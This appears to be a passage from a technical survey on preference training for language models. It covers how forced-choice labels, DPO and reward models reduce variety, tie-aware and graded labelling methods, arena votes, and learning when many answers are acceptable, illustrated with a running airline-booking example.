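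To test the role of the objective more directly, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on one set of human preference pairs, using either DPO or their own method, which controls variety separately from closeness to the starting model. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. The new method produced more varied text from the same pairs. Forced choices may create the small leads, but β determines how far training magnifies them.

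### What else could explain the loss?

The Olmo 3 results are weak evidence about forced choices in particular. Karouzos and colleagues didn't compare ordinary preference pairs with labels that allow ties, and some of the Instruct pairs were judged by a GPT model rather than by people. Most of the loss of variety also happened before DPO began.

The largest single loss of variety came from fine-tuning the Think models on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, all written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think model, but their examples came from more sources, and they regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Narrow example data can therefore reduce variety even when training involves no comparisons. Single-winner targets may still contribute, because fine-tuning treats each example as the response to copy, but the study doesn't separate that effect from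 the effect of having so few teachers.

Some of the variety is also lost because the model makes fewer mistakes. The base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the final Think model solved 93%. Wrong answers come in many forms, so a model that makes fewer of them will look less varied. To separate the two effects, the researchers measured variety again among correct responses only. On tasks with exact formatting instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of coding problems, and less than 10% on another.

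Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety, even when a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 study of this kind of training, found that models eventually solved fewer of their own training questions than the base model did with the same number of attempts. After a model settled on one kind of answer to the questions it could solve, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied. Among the RL-Zero models, those trained on coding tests kept 88% of the base model's variety, and those trained on checkable instructions kept 99%.

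### The Ties test

If forced choices teach reward models arbitrary preferences, prompts with several correct answers should reveal those preferences. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model must score the one good response above three bad ones. The Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven.

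The Ties score combines two checks. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The gap between correct and incorrect answers should also be larger than the spread from the highest-scoring correct answer to the lowest. Two invented reward models show the difference, with brown as the wrong answer:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Gap (violet − brown) | Spread (red − violet) |
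|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both models put every colour of the rainbow above brown, but only Model 1 has a gap larger than its spread. Training a policy with Model 2 would reward a switch from violet to red seven times as much as a switch from brown to violet. Malik and colleagues included the second check because they wanted training to push harder towards correct answers than towards less variety among them.

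A reward model can pass both checks and still narrow a policy drastically. Model 1 scores red 0.8 above violet. With β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of red over violet by e⁸, or almost 3,000. The checks also don't supply the missing zero point, because they only compare answers to the same prompt. A model that passes could score the correct answers between 2 and 3 on one prompt and between −4 and −3 on another.

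These are some of the scores from 2025, out of 100:

| Model | Ties | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average was well behind the leaders on Ties. But the score of 88.3 is striking, because Malik and colleagues trained the model that got it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, on pairs that each had a winner. Training on forced choices evidently doesn't prevent a reward model from giving equally good answers similar scores, at least when the answers are as simple as colours.

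The training data make a large difference to the Ties score. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B, one collection of pairs gave a score of 62.4, another gave 56.0, and the two together gave 87.6. The score also rose with model size in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from 34.0 at 0.6 billion parameters to 72.9 at 8 billion, while the average over all subsets rose less, from 61.3 to 78.2.

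Papers from 2026 add few comparable scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports 5.5 and 6.1 for standard reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Skywork's models, built on the same two Qwen3 models but trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, scored 34.0 and 48.7. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation. *VERA* (2026) includes them, but its judges only select answers, so its results have no gap or spread to measure and can't be compared with the published ones. The Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for RewardBench 2 covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

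It is also unclear whether a better Ties score leads to a more varied policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Ties scores predicted the results less well than scores on most other subsets. The researchers attributed this to the tasks not requiring the same skill. They also trained policies with 17 reward models, but compared the policies' benchmark scores, not their variety.

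### Are small preferences worth learning?

A 60/40 split may reflect a real difference between the flights. Both may be acceptable and the morning one still slightly better for most passengers, in which case a reward model that scored them equally would lose useful information.

Amplifying that preference can even be right if the assistant gets one attempt and knows nothing else about the passenger. Suppose future passengers resemble the annotators, so that 60% would pick the morning flight. Always booking that flight gives 60% of passengers the one they would have picked, while booking it 60% of the time to match the annotators' split does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

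The case is even stronger when the minority is mistaken. Slocum and colleagues point out that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random error. Amplification then works like a majority vote. If 40% of annotators wrongly prefer an answer that names a former president, a policy that copies their split will be wrong 40% of the time. A policy trained with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such noise may be one reason their models performed worse when they pushed variety too far.

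Preference training also comes with large gains in quality. In the Olmo 3 study, the final Think and Instruct models had lost 63% of the base model's variety on story prompts, but a GPT judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This doesn't show that small preferences caused the improvement, because most of it could have come from learning to avoid bad stories, which doesn't require ranking the good ones.

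The argument for amplification is weakest when people will use the model many times or when many people will read its answers. A writer who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, even if most readers slightly prefer the first. A reward model's errors also matter most when one answer's lead is small, and training hard on small leads risks over-optimisation.

Whether a developer should amplify a 60/40 split therefore depends on why the annotators split, but a reward model trained on forced choices learns the same lead of 0.405 whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues recover part of the missing information by predicting a distribution of scores, which developed more separate peaks as human annotators disagreed more. Developers can also let annotators record that neither response is better, and tie-aware versions of DPO can learn from these labels. *Direct Diversity Optimization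 for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes such versions among the remedies for lost variety.

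## Do tie labels and graded labels record which answers are acceptable?

An annotator who can answer "tie" doesn't have to invent a preference between two good flights. Some datasets also record how strong each preference is, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Both kinds of label can make a reward model more accurate. But they record only the gap between two responses, so two useless answers can get the same "tie" label as two excellent ones.

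### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry formula

Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that people can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. Suppose responses A and B have scores *a* and *b*, and call *p* = exp(*a*) and *q* = exp(*b*) their strengths. Bradley-Terry gives A a *p* / (*p* + *q*) chance of winning. Rao and Kupper's version has three outcomes:

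P(A wins) = *p* / (*p* + ν*q*)

P(B wins) = *q* / (*q* + ν*p*)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)*pq* / ((*p* + ν*q*)(*q* + ν*p*))

The parameter ν sets how readily people declare ties. With ν = 1 they never do, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. If the morning and evening flights are equally strong (*p* = *q* = 1) and ν = 3, each flight wins with probability 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, and they tie with probability (9 − 1) / (4 × 4), or 50%.

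Davidson (1970) wanted to keep a property of Bradley-Terry that these formulas lose. If A is twice as strong as B, Bradley-Terry has A winning twice as often as B. With ν = 3, Rao and Kupper's formulas give A 40% and B 14%, so A wins 2.8 times as often. Davidson made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which keeps the ratio at two:

P(A wins) = *p* / (*p* + *q* + 2ν√(*pq*))

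P(tie) = 2ν√(*pq*) / (*p* + *q* + 2ν√(*pq*))

In this version, ties never occur when ν = 0, and two equal responses tie half the time when ν = 1. The table compares the two versions, using ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson.

| A's lead in score | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
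| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% |

Only the lead matters in either version, so a reward model trained on ties still has no zero point.

### Training on ties

Developers often throw away near-ties before they run DPO. The Llama 3 team, for example, kept only the pairs in which annotators called one response "better" or "significantly better". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO could learn from near-ties.

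In DPO, a response's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. With β = 0.1, if training has doubled the morning flight's probability and left the evening flight's unchanged, the morning flight leads by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Chen, Yang and colleagues put these scores into the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas. Training on a win then raises the winner's lead, as in ordinary DPO, and training on a tie moves the lead towards zero.

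A lead of zero leaves the odds between two responses where the starting model had them, so the two need not be equally likely. If that model favoured the evening flight by nine to one, training on a tie keeps the odds at nine to one.

For the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The researchers also trained a smaller model to write summaries, using an ordinary DPO model to find the closest pair for each prompt.

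Ordinary DPO did worse on both tasks when its data included the tied pairs, each with a nominal winner. The tie-aware versions did about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the starting model. They also learned to tell ties from wins. These results are for new translation pairs, with β = 0.1 and the Rao-Kupper formulas deciding whether each pair counts as a tie:

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Standard deviation of the lead on tied pairs |
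|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A model trained only on pairs with a clear winner still showed strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. In one such pair, it scored one translation 13 points above the other, which under Bradley-Terry means odds of more than 400,000 to one. Training on ties largely removed these preferences. But the metric matched translations only by how close they were in quality, so a tied pair could contain two poor translations, and the training treated it exactly like a pair of good ones.

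Other researchers soon adopted the same formulas. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proves that leaving out ties biases the measured strength of preferences, even when the true distributions of prompts and responses are known. *TODO* (2024) uses Rao and Kupper's work to build a training method for three-way preferences (better, worse or tied). *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, sets the tie parameter to 5, which gives two equally good videos a two-thirds chance of a tie.

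*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) infers ties instead of asking annotators for them. It starts with ordinary DPO, then uses how strongly the model favours one response over the other in each pair to estimate whether the label is right, reversed or uninformative. It reinforces, reverses or neutralises the label accordingly. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its responses beat those from ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

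### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, consider the extra tie parameter unnecessary, because a reward model has to capture what people prefer, not predict how often they will call a tie. They turn each label into a number *z*, the share of people who would prefer the first response. A tie becomes 0.5, "slightly better" becomes 0.75 and "better" becomes 1. The loss is the same as for the 60/40 split over the flights, with *z* and 1 − *z* in place of the two shares, so one annotator's label supplies both. A tie pulls the lead towards zero, and "slightly better" pulls it towards ln 3, or about 1.1.

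The method assumes that labels average out to the true share of people who prefer each response. Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Without such an instruction, an annotator might well call a flight that is one dollar cheaper "slightly better", even though nearly everyone would prefer it.

To test the idea, they had a large reward model estimate the probability that one response beats another, then drew labels at random so that they averaged out to that probability. They trained two small reward models on the labels and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark with the Ties subset:

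| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties gave most of the gain, and two further levels added less than a point. Both gains might be smaller with labels from real annotators, because the simulated labels were built to satisfy the averaging assumption.

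Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used human labels from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In earlier methods, developers chose by hand how much each level should count. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried requiring a score lead of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead place six cut-offs along the range of possible leads and learn their positions together with the scores. A lead between the two middle cut-offs most likely means "about the same", and a lead beyond the highest means "significantly better".

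They compared this method with three older ones, using three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetrical cut-offs came first in 7 of the 12 settings, and an older method came first in 4. It averaged 71.1 out of 100 across all 12, compared with 69.4 for the best older method. It predicted the exact label for 29.7% of new pairs and came within one level for 72.5%.

The difference was larger in a comparison with plain Bradley-Terry training. The reward model made 282 errors on RewardBench instead of 433, and when it scored the wrong response higher, the average gap was 0.5 instead of 3.8. The smaller gap may partly reflect smaller scores overall, because the method penalises large cut-offs, which also discourages large scores. Even so, a policy trained on these scores would get less reward for following the reward model's mistakes.

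### What a tie leaves out

None of these cut-offs separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, because they are based only on how much better one response is than the other. An annotator can label a response "slightly better" when both responses are excellent or when both are useless. The table shows what different labels record when an annotator sees no difference between two responses.

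| Label | Two good flights | Two useless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | One wins | One wins |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | Tie |
| Graded comparison | About the same | About the same |
| Choice with "tie" and "both are bad" | Tie | Both are bad |
| A grade for each response | Acceptable, acceptable | Unacceptable, unacceptable |

Cho and colleagues say their tie state covers pairs that are similarly good, similarly bad or too hard to judge. That is reasonable for their purpose, since none of these pairs should push the policy in either direction. But a developer who wants the set of acceptable answers needs to separate these three cases.

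An experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues shows that ties carry little information about quality. Reward models trained with 75% tied pairs were about as accurate on RewardBench as those trained with none. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible.

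On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a voter who has a minimum standard and picks "both are bad" when neither answer meets it. If voters behave this way, "both are bad" is a judgement on each answer separately, even though voters give it while comparing two. A vote for one answer also implies that the winner is acceptable, but the loser may or may not be.

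Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use these votes to give scores a zero point. They extend the Rao-Kupper model by imagining a third, "bad" competitor with a score of zero. With strengths *p* and *q* as before,

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + *p* + *q*)

If two models both score 2 on a prompt, the predicted chance of a "both are bad" vote is 6%. If both score 0 it is 33%, and if both score −2 it is 79%. The prediction changes even though the difference between the scores is always zero, so adding a constant to every score no longer leaves the fit to the votes unchanged.

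Many analyses discard the information about whether both answers were bad. *RSI Arena* (2026) counts both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each model. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ties as half a win and drops "both are bad" votes. These methods can make sense for ranking models, but they don't show whether the top model's answers are good enough to use.

### What draws on a leaderboard measure

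Leaderboards have often borrowed their rating systems from chess, where a draw suggests that two players are about equally strong. A draw between two language models therefore moves their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether draws do suggest equal strength in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using about 160,000 arena votes, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They predicted each vote in order from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings.

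Predictions improved when the ratings ignored draws, even though the researchers still scored predictions of draws. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Elo, the chess system, gained the most, and its accuracy on votes about image prompts rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Dropping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so having less data doesn't explain the improvement.

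Draws seem to depend more on the prompt than on the models. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty than on others, and 35% more likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. For example, if someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both say Paris. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs.

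This finding is no reason to drop ties when training a reward model. "Tie" is the right label for two answers that both say Paris, even though it is little evidence of which model is stronger overall. The finding does suggest that the tie parameter should vary with the prompt, as it does in the model by Frick and colleagues. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also found that a single tie parameter fits arena votes poorly, but it varied the parameter by pair of models. Tang and colleagues treated all draws as one kind, so their results don't show how many were between two good answers.

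### Grading one response at a time

An annotator can also grade each response separately, as raters do with possible trajectories for a self-driving car. The standard statistical model for such grades gives each response a score *s* and puts cut-offs on the same scale. With cut-offs *c*₁ and *c*₂ between three ordinal bands,

P(unacceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s* − *c*₁))

P(unacceptable or acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s* − *c*₂))

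Suppose a reply scores 1 and the cut-offs are 0 and 2. The chance that an annotator labels it "unacceptable" is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%. The chance of "acceptable" or lower is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The chance of "acceptable" is therefore 73% − 27% = 46%, and the chance of "excellent" is 100% − 73% = 27%.

Afsharrad and colleagues start from this same model but replace the score of one response with the difference between two responses' scores, which removes the information about acceptability. When annotators grade each response on its own, raising the reply's score from 1 to 4 without moving the cut-offs would cut the predicted chance of "unacceptable" from 27% to 2%, and the prediction would no longer match the annotators' grades. Adding 3 to every score and every cut-off would still leave the predictions unchanged, so the position of zero is arbitrary. But the grades determine how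 far each response is from the cut-off, which the airline needs to know before it sends a reply.

The model needs only one cut-off when there are two grades, good and bad. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy directly on two-grade labels, desirable and undesirable, and doesn't need two responses to the same prompt. An annotator can therefore mark both flights desirable without ranking one below the other.

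That advantage depends on how developers obtain the labels. If they convert preference pairs by marking every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, an excellent answer that lost to another excellent answer counts as bad. Cho and colleagues tested KTO-Pair, a version for paired data, on three base models. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it beat ordinary DPO 49%, 57% and 51% of the time, while their own method beat DPO 54%, 59% and 63% of the time. These results show that KTO-Pair is competitive on paired data, but they don't measure what KTO gains when annotators judge each response on its own.

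### How model judges handle ties

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, and these may use ties very differently from people. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay et al., 2025) examined about 5,100 votes on answers from models with web search. People called 20.5% of the pairs ties and another 11.4% "both bad". GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties, and it picked the opposite winner to the human voter in 1,102 cases. GPT-4.1's instructions probably explain part of the gap, because they had no "both bad" option and recommended a tie only when two answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information.

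The researchers also scored each answer separately by how many relevant facts it contained, and called a tie when the scores were within 0.07 of each other. This method reduced the number of opposite winners to 817, but agreed with people less often when they had a clear favourite.

Model judges often give two responses the same grade when they grade each one separately. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 models separately graded the responses in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same grade about 42% of the time on a five-point scale and about 27% of the time on a ten-point scale.

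Girrbach and colleagues consider these ties a flaw because they want to pick the best of several responses. For a developer who only needs to know which responses are acceptable, two good responses should get the same grade. Unstable grades are a problem for both purposes. When each model graded the same response ten times, the steadiest models gave their most common grade only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40% to 50% of the time. Some models also gave rejected responses an average grade of 7 to 8 out of 10. With a cut-off in that range, a response could be acceptable in one run and unacceptable in the next.

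One remedy is to average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the grade is always 7.4. Another is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the grade. Both identified the preferred response at least as well as ordinary ten-point grades did. The "yes" probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so they matched five-point grades less well. This matters less if the developer wants a yes-or-no answer.

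### People's standards change

Human judgements of acceptability can also shift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

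In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because it persisted at 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single question. A change in who was voting doesn't seem to explain it either, because people whose votes spanned at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also started out harsher than earlier newcomers had.

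The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as better models appeared. Simon suggested in 1955 that aspiration levels rise as satisfactory options become easier to find. The airline may therefore want to change its cut-off over time, since a reply that impressed passengers in 2023 may annoy them now. But if it pools labels from several years without recording their dates, its reward model will learn a mixture of old and new standards.

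Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that a developer can correct for much of this drift. For each of the most frequently judged models, they measured how harshly people voted each month on pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An annotation team could do the same by mixing a fixed set of old responses into every new batch and checking how their grades change.

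## How can a model be trained when any acceptable answer will do?

Suppose that after the flight is cancelled, a model books the morning flight with probability 0.5, books the evening flight with probability 0.3 and does nothing with probability 0.2. Both bookings are acceptable, but the training example contains only the evening flight because its writer happened to book that one.

Suppose a model gives the morning flight a probability of 0.5 and the answer recorded in the training data a probability of 0.3, and both are acceptable. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the negative logarithm of the recorded answer's probability as its loss, which gives −ln 0.3, or 1.20. A loss on the whole acceptable set uses the total probability of the acceptable answers instead, which gives −ln(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.22. The second loss is lower because it also counts the morning flight as correct, which makes the model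 right 80% of the time.

The two losses also change the model differently. Suppose each action has its own raw score, and the model converts scores to probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to add up to one. Training then moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. The table shows how strongly each loss changes the scores. It also includes a third loss, which averages the ordinary one over both bookings, as if each appeared once in the data.

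| Loss | Value | Push on morning flight | Push on evening flight | Push on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the evening flight | 1.20 | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Accept either flight | 0.22 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.20 |
| Copy both flights equally | 0.95 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

All three push equally hard against doing nothing. But copying the evening flight pushes two and a half times as hard against the equally acceptable morning flight, only because the model was more likely to choose that flight than to do nothing. One full step in that direction would cut the probability of the morning flight from 50% to 28%, and that of doing nothing only from 20% to 15%.

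### Why accepting any answer doesn't preserve variety

The set loss is zero whenever the acceptable answers have all the probability, whether the model splits it evenly between the flights or always books the morning one. It also tends to widen any gap between acceptable answers, because it reinforces the more likely one more strongly. If training continued in tiny steps until the model did nothing only 1% of the time, it would book the morning flight about 78% of the time and the evening flight about 21%. The odds of morning over evening would have risen from 5:3 to almost 4:1.

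A pass/fail reward from a verifier has the same effect. If each booking earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0, the average reward is 0.8, which is the total probability of the acceptable answers. The set loss is the negative logarithm of that number, so raising the reward and lowering the loss change the model in the same direction.

Adding the usual penalty for straying from the starting model changes this. The best policy then multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the two flights keep their original odds of 5 to 3. If a learned reward model slightly preferred one flight, training would magnify that preference, as in the 60/40 example. But the penalty can only preserve variety that the starting model already has, and real training may not reach the best policy.

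Developers can train a model directly for variety. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from stated distributions. In one version, they calculated the correct probability of every next token and trained the model to match it. For example, a model picking a whole number from 1 to 10 with equal chances, one digit at a time, should start with "1" 20% of the time, since both 1 and 10 start that way. After the "1", it should stop half the time and write "0" the other half. In the other version, they trained on many numbers drawn from the distribution, which took about ten times as many updates.

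Both versions reduced the sampling error on new kinds of distribution, typically by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to requests they had not trained on, such as naming a random city. However, some models got worse at arithmetic. A developer also has to decide which distribution to aim for, because a set of acceptable answers doesn't show how often the model should give each one.

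Pass/fail rewards also depend on the verifier being right. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited two collections of automatically generated reasoning problems. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in one collection and in nine problem generators in the other. One scorer gave full marks to any non-empty answer, so a model trained with it would get the same reward for nonsense as for a correct answer and would learn nothing about the task.

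### Learning from one correct answer per prompt

Developers often have only demonstrations, each showing one good response to one prompt, without a verifier or a list of acceptable answers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the policy to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. This works well if a fairly small set of candidate policies includes one that matches exactly how often the demonstrator gives each answer.

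Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule for what counts as correct is simple, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. For example, describing what makes a proof valid is easier than predicting which valid proof a particular student will write. They prove that this is the weaker assumption when the demonstrator is always correct. In the extreme case where every answer is correct, a model can succeed with no data, but no amount of data would let it match the demonstrator's arbitrary choices on prompts it hasn't seen.

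One of their proofs shows how maximum likelihood can fail. Translated to the airline, it has one prompt and two candidate rules:

- Under the morning rule, the assistant may ask the passenger or book any of nine morning flights.
- Under the evening rule, it may ask the passenger or book any of ten evening flights.

Suppose the evening rule is the true one and the demonstrator always asks. The developer considers one policy for each rule, and each policy spreads its probability evenly over the answers its rule allows. The morning policy asks with probability 1/10 and the evening policy with probability 1/11, so the morning policy fits the demonstrations better. If the developer chooses it, it books an unacceptable morning flight 90% of the time, even though asking would always have been acceptable. More data strengthens the preference for the wrong policy, and after 100 demonstrations the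 likelihood of the morning policy is almost 14,000 times that of the evening policy.

A more flexible policy would avoid this error by learning to ask every time. But if it can treat every prompt separately, the likelihood doesn't constrain how it answers new prompts. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which such a policy copies the right answer on every training prompt and gives the wrong one everywhere else. Because their proof uses the worst of many policies that fit the data equally well, it shows only that maximum likelihood alone doesn't guarantee right answers to new prompts. Neural networks usually carry patterns over to similar prompts, so they may not do this badly.

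Their own method keeps a weight for every candidate rule, starting at 1. For each prompt, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that allow each answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees the demonstration, but never finds out whether its own answer was correct. It sets the weight of every rule that forbids the demonstration to zero. It doubles the weight of every rule that allows the demonstration but forbids the learner's answer. Here is one update with eight rules:

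| What the rules allow | Number of rules | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the learner's answer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the demonstration | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The total weight cannot rise. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that allow only its answer have at least as much total weight as the rules that allow only the demonstration. The update therefore removes at least as much weight as it adds.

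The true rule allows every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and that weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After *M* mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the total weight of all the rules, and that total is at most the number of rules the learner started with. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of starting rules. With 1,000 candidate rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many answers are possible. Without the doubling, a learner that took a simple vote among the remaining rules could make 499 or more mistakes.

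In the example with two rules, asking has a total weight of 2 and every flight has a weight of 1, so the learner asks from the start and is always right.

To answer new prompts, the learner goes through the *m* demonstrations once, then picks one of its *m* intermediate stages at random for each new prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

(16 log₂ |R| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / *m*

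where |R| is the number of candidate rules. With a million rules, about 38,000 demonstrations guarantee an error rate of 1% or less with 95% confidence.

This guarantee is far from practical for fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a rule as a neural network that scores answers, with 32 bits for each parameter. For a network with a billion parameters, the same formula requires about 51 trillion demonstrations. A direct implementation would also have to store a separate weight for every possible network. They leave open whether a workable approximation exists and whether it would outperform ordinary fine-tuning.

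### What a single answer can't reveal

That logarithmic bound gives no guarantee if there are infinitely many possible rules. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and compares three kinds of training data: the full acceptable set for each prompt, a pass/fail verdict on one proposed answer, and a single demonstration. It shows that demonstrations can be far less informative than the other two.

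One of their examples has only three possible answers, which could be asking, the morning flight and the evening flight. There are two possibilities:

- Asking is always acceptable, and so is exactly one of the two flights, but which one varies between passengers without any pattern.
- Asking is never acceptable, and both flights always are.

One complete set of acceptable actions, or one pass/fail verdict on asking, shows the assistant whether asking is acceptable. It can then always ask if so, and always book the morning flight if not. But if the demonstrator only ever books flights, every booking is consistent with both possibilities, so no number of demonstrations can show whether asking is safe. Booking isn't safe either, because under the first possibility the assistant can't predict which flight a new passenger would accept.

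Even when a model can learn from demonstrations alone, it may need many more of them than it would need full sets of correct answers. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that if each prompt has at most ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε can grow as fast as 1/ε^ℓ. With up to three correct answers per prompt, halving the error rate can take eight times as many demonstrations, but only about twice as many full sets. These are worst cases, and some equally complex families of rules are much easier to learn.

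When the list of possible answers is finite, a model can learn from pass/fail verdicts whatever it can learn from full sets of acceptable answers. The data required for this guarantee grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, because the method proposes answers at random. The method is therefore practical for a choice among three airline actions but not for essays.

The demonstrator may also be imperfect. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that a model then gains a lot if it may return several answers and is judged only on the best one. The training data still contain one demonstration for each sampled prompt. Suppose one of two answers is right, and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A model that must return only the more common answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations for a 95% chance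 of being right, while a model that may return two answers can return both.

If a model must match an imperfect demonstrator to within ε, the worst-case number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε² when it returns one answer and as 1/ε when it returns two or more. The benefit disappears if nobody can tell which of the answers is good.

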